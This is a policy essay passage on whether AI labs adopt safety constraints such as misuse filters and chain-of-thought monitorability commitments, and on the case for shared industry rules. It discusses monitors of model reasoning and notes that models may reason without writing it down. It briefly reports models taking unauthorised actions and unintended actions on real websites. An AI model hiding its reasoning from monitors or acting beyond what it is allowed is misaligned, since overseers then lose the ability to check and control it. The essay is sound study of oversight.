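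### Whether low costs lead to adoption

Anthropic's filters are the clearest case of a constraint that came to need less computation and became more common. By early 2026, Anthropic had cut the extra computation they need from about 24 per cent to about 1 per cent. But it had already launched Claude Opus 4 with filters of this kind in May 2025, so that reduction can't explain why it first adopted them.

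Anthropic extended its filters for Fable 5, and their lower computational overhead may have made this easier. The company accepted many more lost answers once the filters needed little computation. It also had reason to extend the filters because more capable models were more dangerous without them.

OpenAI has said that it may become necessary to accept a monitorability tax. So far it has started to publish monitorability results but has not announced that it will give up capability to improve them. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues promised to report results in the system cards (safety documents) of future reasoning models, as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. They also added results to the cards of four earlier models and released most of their tests so that rivals could report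 their own.

Korbak and colleagues, who include employees of several rival laboratories writing as individuals, had asked developers to go beyond publishing scores and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer that went ahead with an architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored would explain the decision in the system card. They did not want an absolute rule, since a training method might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. OpenAI's promise covers the reporting, which is the least demanding part. The company also aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, but Guan and colleagues don't say how much capability it loses by doing so.

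Guan and colleagues also describe a mistake that shows how selection can distort a published result. In one test, monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run. The test was meant to include only problems on which a hint made the model underperform, but it also included many on which the model had done worse by chance. The researchers now use some of the model's answers to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few problems remained late in the run for a reliable score, and the apparent fall disappeared.

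Selective publication can bias reported capability costs. Suppose a constraint lowers a model's score by two points, and estimates of the drop vary around that figure with a standard deviation of two points. If companies publish only the estimates below two points, the published average will be about 0.4 points.

Even accurate estimates can mislead readers if companies publish them only for the constraints they adopt. Suppose a company tests ten constraints that reduce capability by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 per cent, and adopts the three with the smallest reductions. The published average will be 2 per cent, although the average for all ten is 5.5 per cent. Readers also couldn't tell whether the company rejected the other seven because of their effect on capability.

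The decisions covered here differ in what the companies disclosed:

| Decision | Published information on cost | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek keeps its language reward | Training curves for a small model | Readability |
| Anthropic filters weapons requests | Overhead and refusal rates | Catastrophic misuse |
| Anthropic adds wider filters to Fable | Share of sessions affected | Misuse in biology and cybersecurity |
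| OpenAI avoids strong training pressure on the chain of thought | No figure | Keeping it useful to monitors |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic suspends internet access in evaluations | No figure | Unintended actions on real websites |

Most of the figures concern constraints that a company had adopted or was preparing to adopt, so they can't show that low costs lead to adoption. In the last two rows, the company was responding to a problem it had just found, and cost seems to have mattered less than the risk of doing nothing. Figures may be missing there because the companies had to act quickly and had little time for an ablation, not because they were hiding anything.

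Laboratories sometimes publish large capability costs. OpenAI's researchers reported the 20-point legibility tax for an experimental method, and outside researchers have measured high costs for methods that no large company has announced plans to use. But to find out whether cost drives adoption, outsiders would need to see what laboratories measured for the constraints they rejected.

### Rules that make every rival pay

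A shared rule can make a constraint worthwhile that no company would adopt alone. Suppose two companies each earn 100. A constraint costs its adopter 5, and each company that adopts it lowers the risk of a disaster by an amount worth 8 to both. If only one adopts it, customers worth 20 move to the other. The first company's results are:

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | 111 | 83 |
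| Company does not | 128 | 100 |

Each company does better without the constraint, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 100. They would each have 111 if a rule made them both adopt it. If customers worth only 2 would move, however, each company would gain by adopting the constraint even without a rule. Making a constraint less noticeable to customers can therefore achieve the same result as requiring every company to adopt it.

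OpenAI now makes an argument close to Leike's. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. They say shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company specifies neither the threshold nor what a developer must show to pass.

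Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses much of the improvement that comes from a chain of thought. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A limit on how low perplexity can go might still help with monitoring, since lower perplexity seems to let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

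Amodei wants legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a limit on how quickly a new model can help build the next. OpenAI says it will work on voluntary standards with other laboratories, with or without government support, and seek compatible international ones. Voluntary standards can start sooner than legislation, but a company can abandon them when a rival does, as OpenAI reserved the right to do in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expresses doubt that all the leading developers will easily agree.

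Some legal requirements apply to several companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework comparing its practices with California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says some of its practices go beyond what the law requires, which suggests legal duties aren't the only reason it accepts the costs of these practices.

The American government has also intervened with individual companies. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Tech Brew reports that Altman told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an order to cut off foreign nationals' access. Such interventions can favor rivals that aren't under review at the time, whereas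 a general rule would apply to every company.

Even a general rule wouldn't affect every company equally. A required biology filter would matter more to a company with many customers in drug development. A company that publishes its model's weights can't make everyone who downloads them run the filter. A slowdown may also benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for one, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Legislators therefore have a reason to get cost estimates from someone other than the companies that would have to follow the rules, though this doesn't make the case for shared rules wrong.
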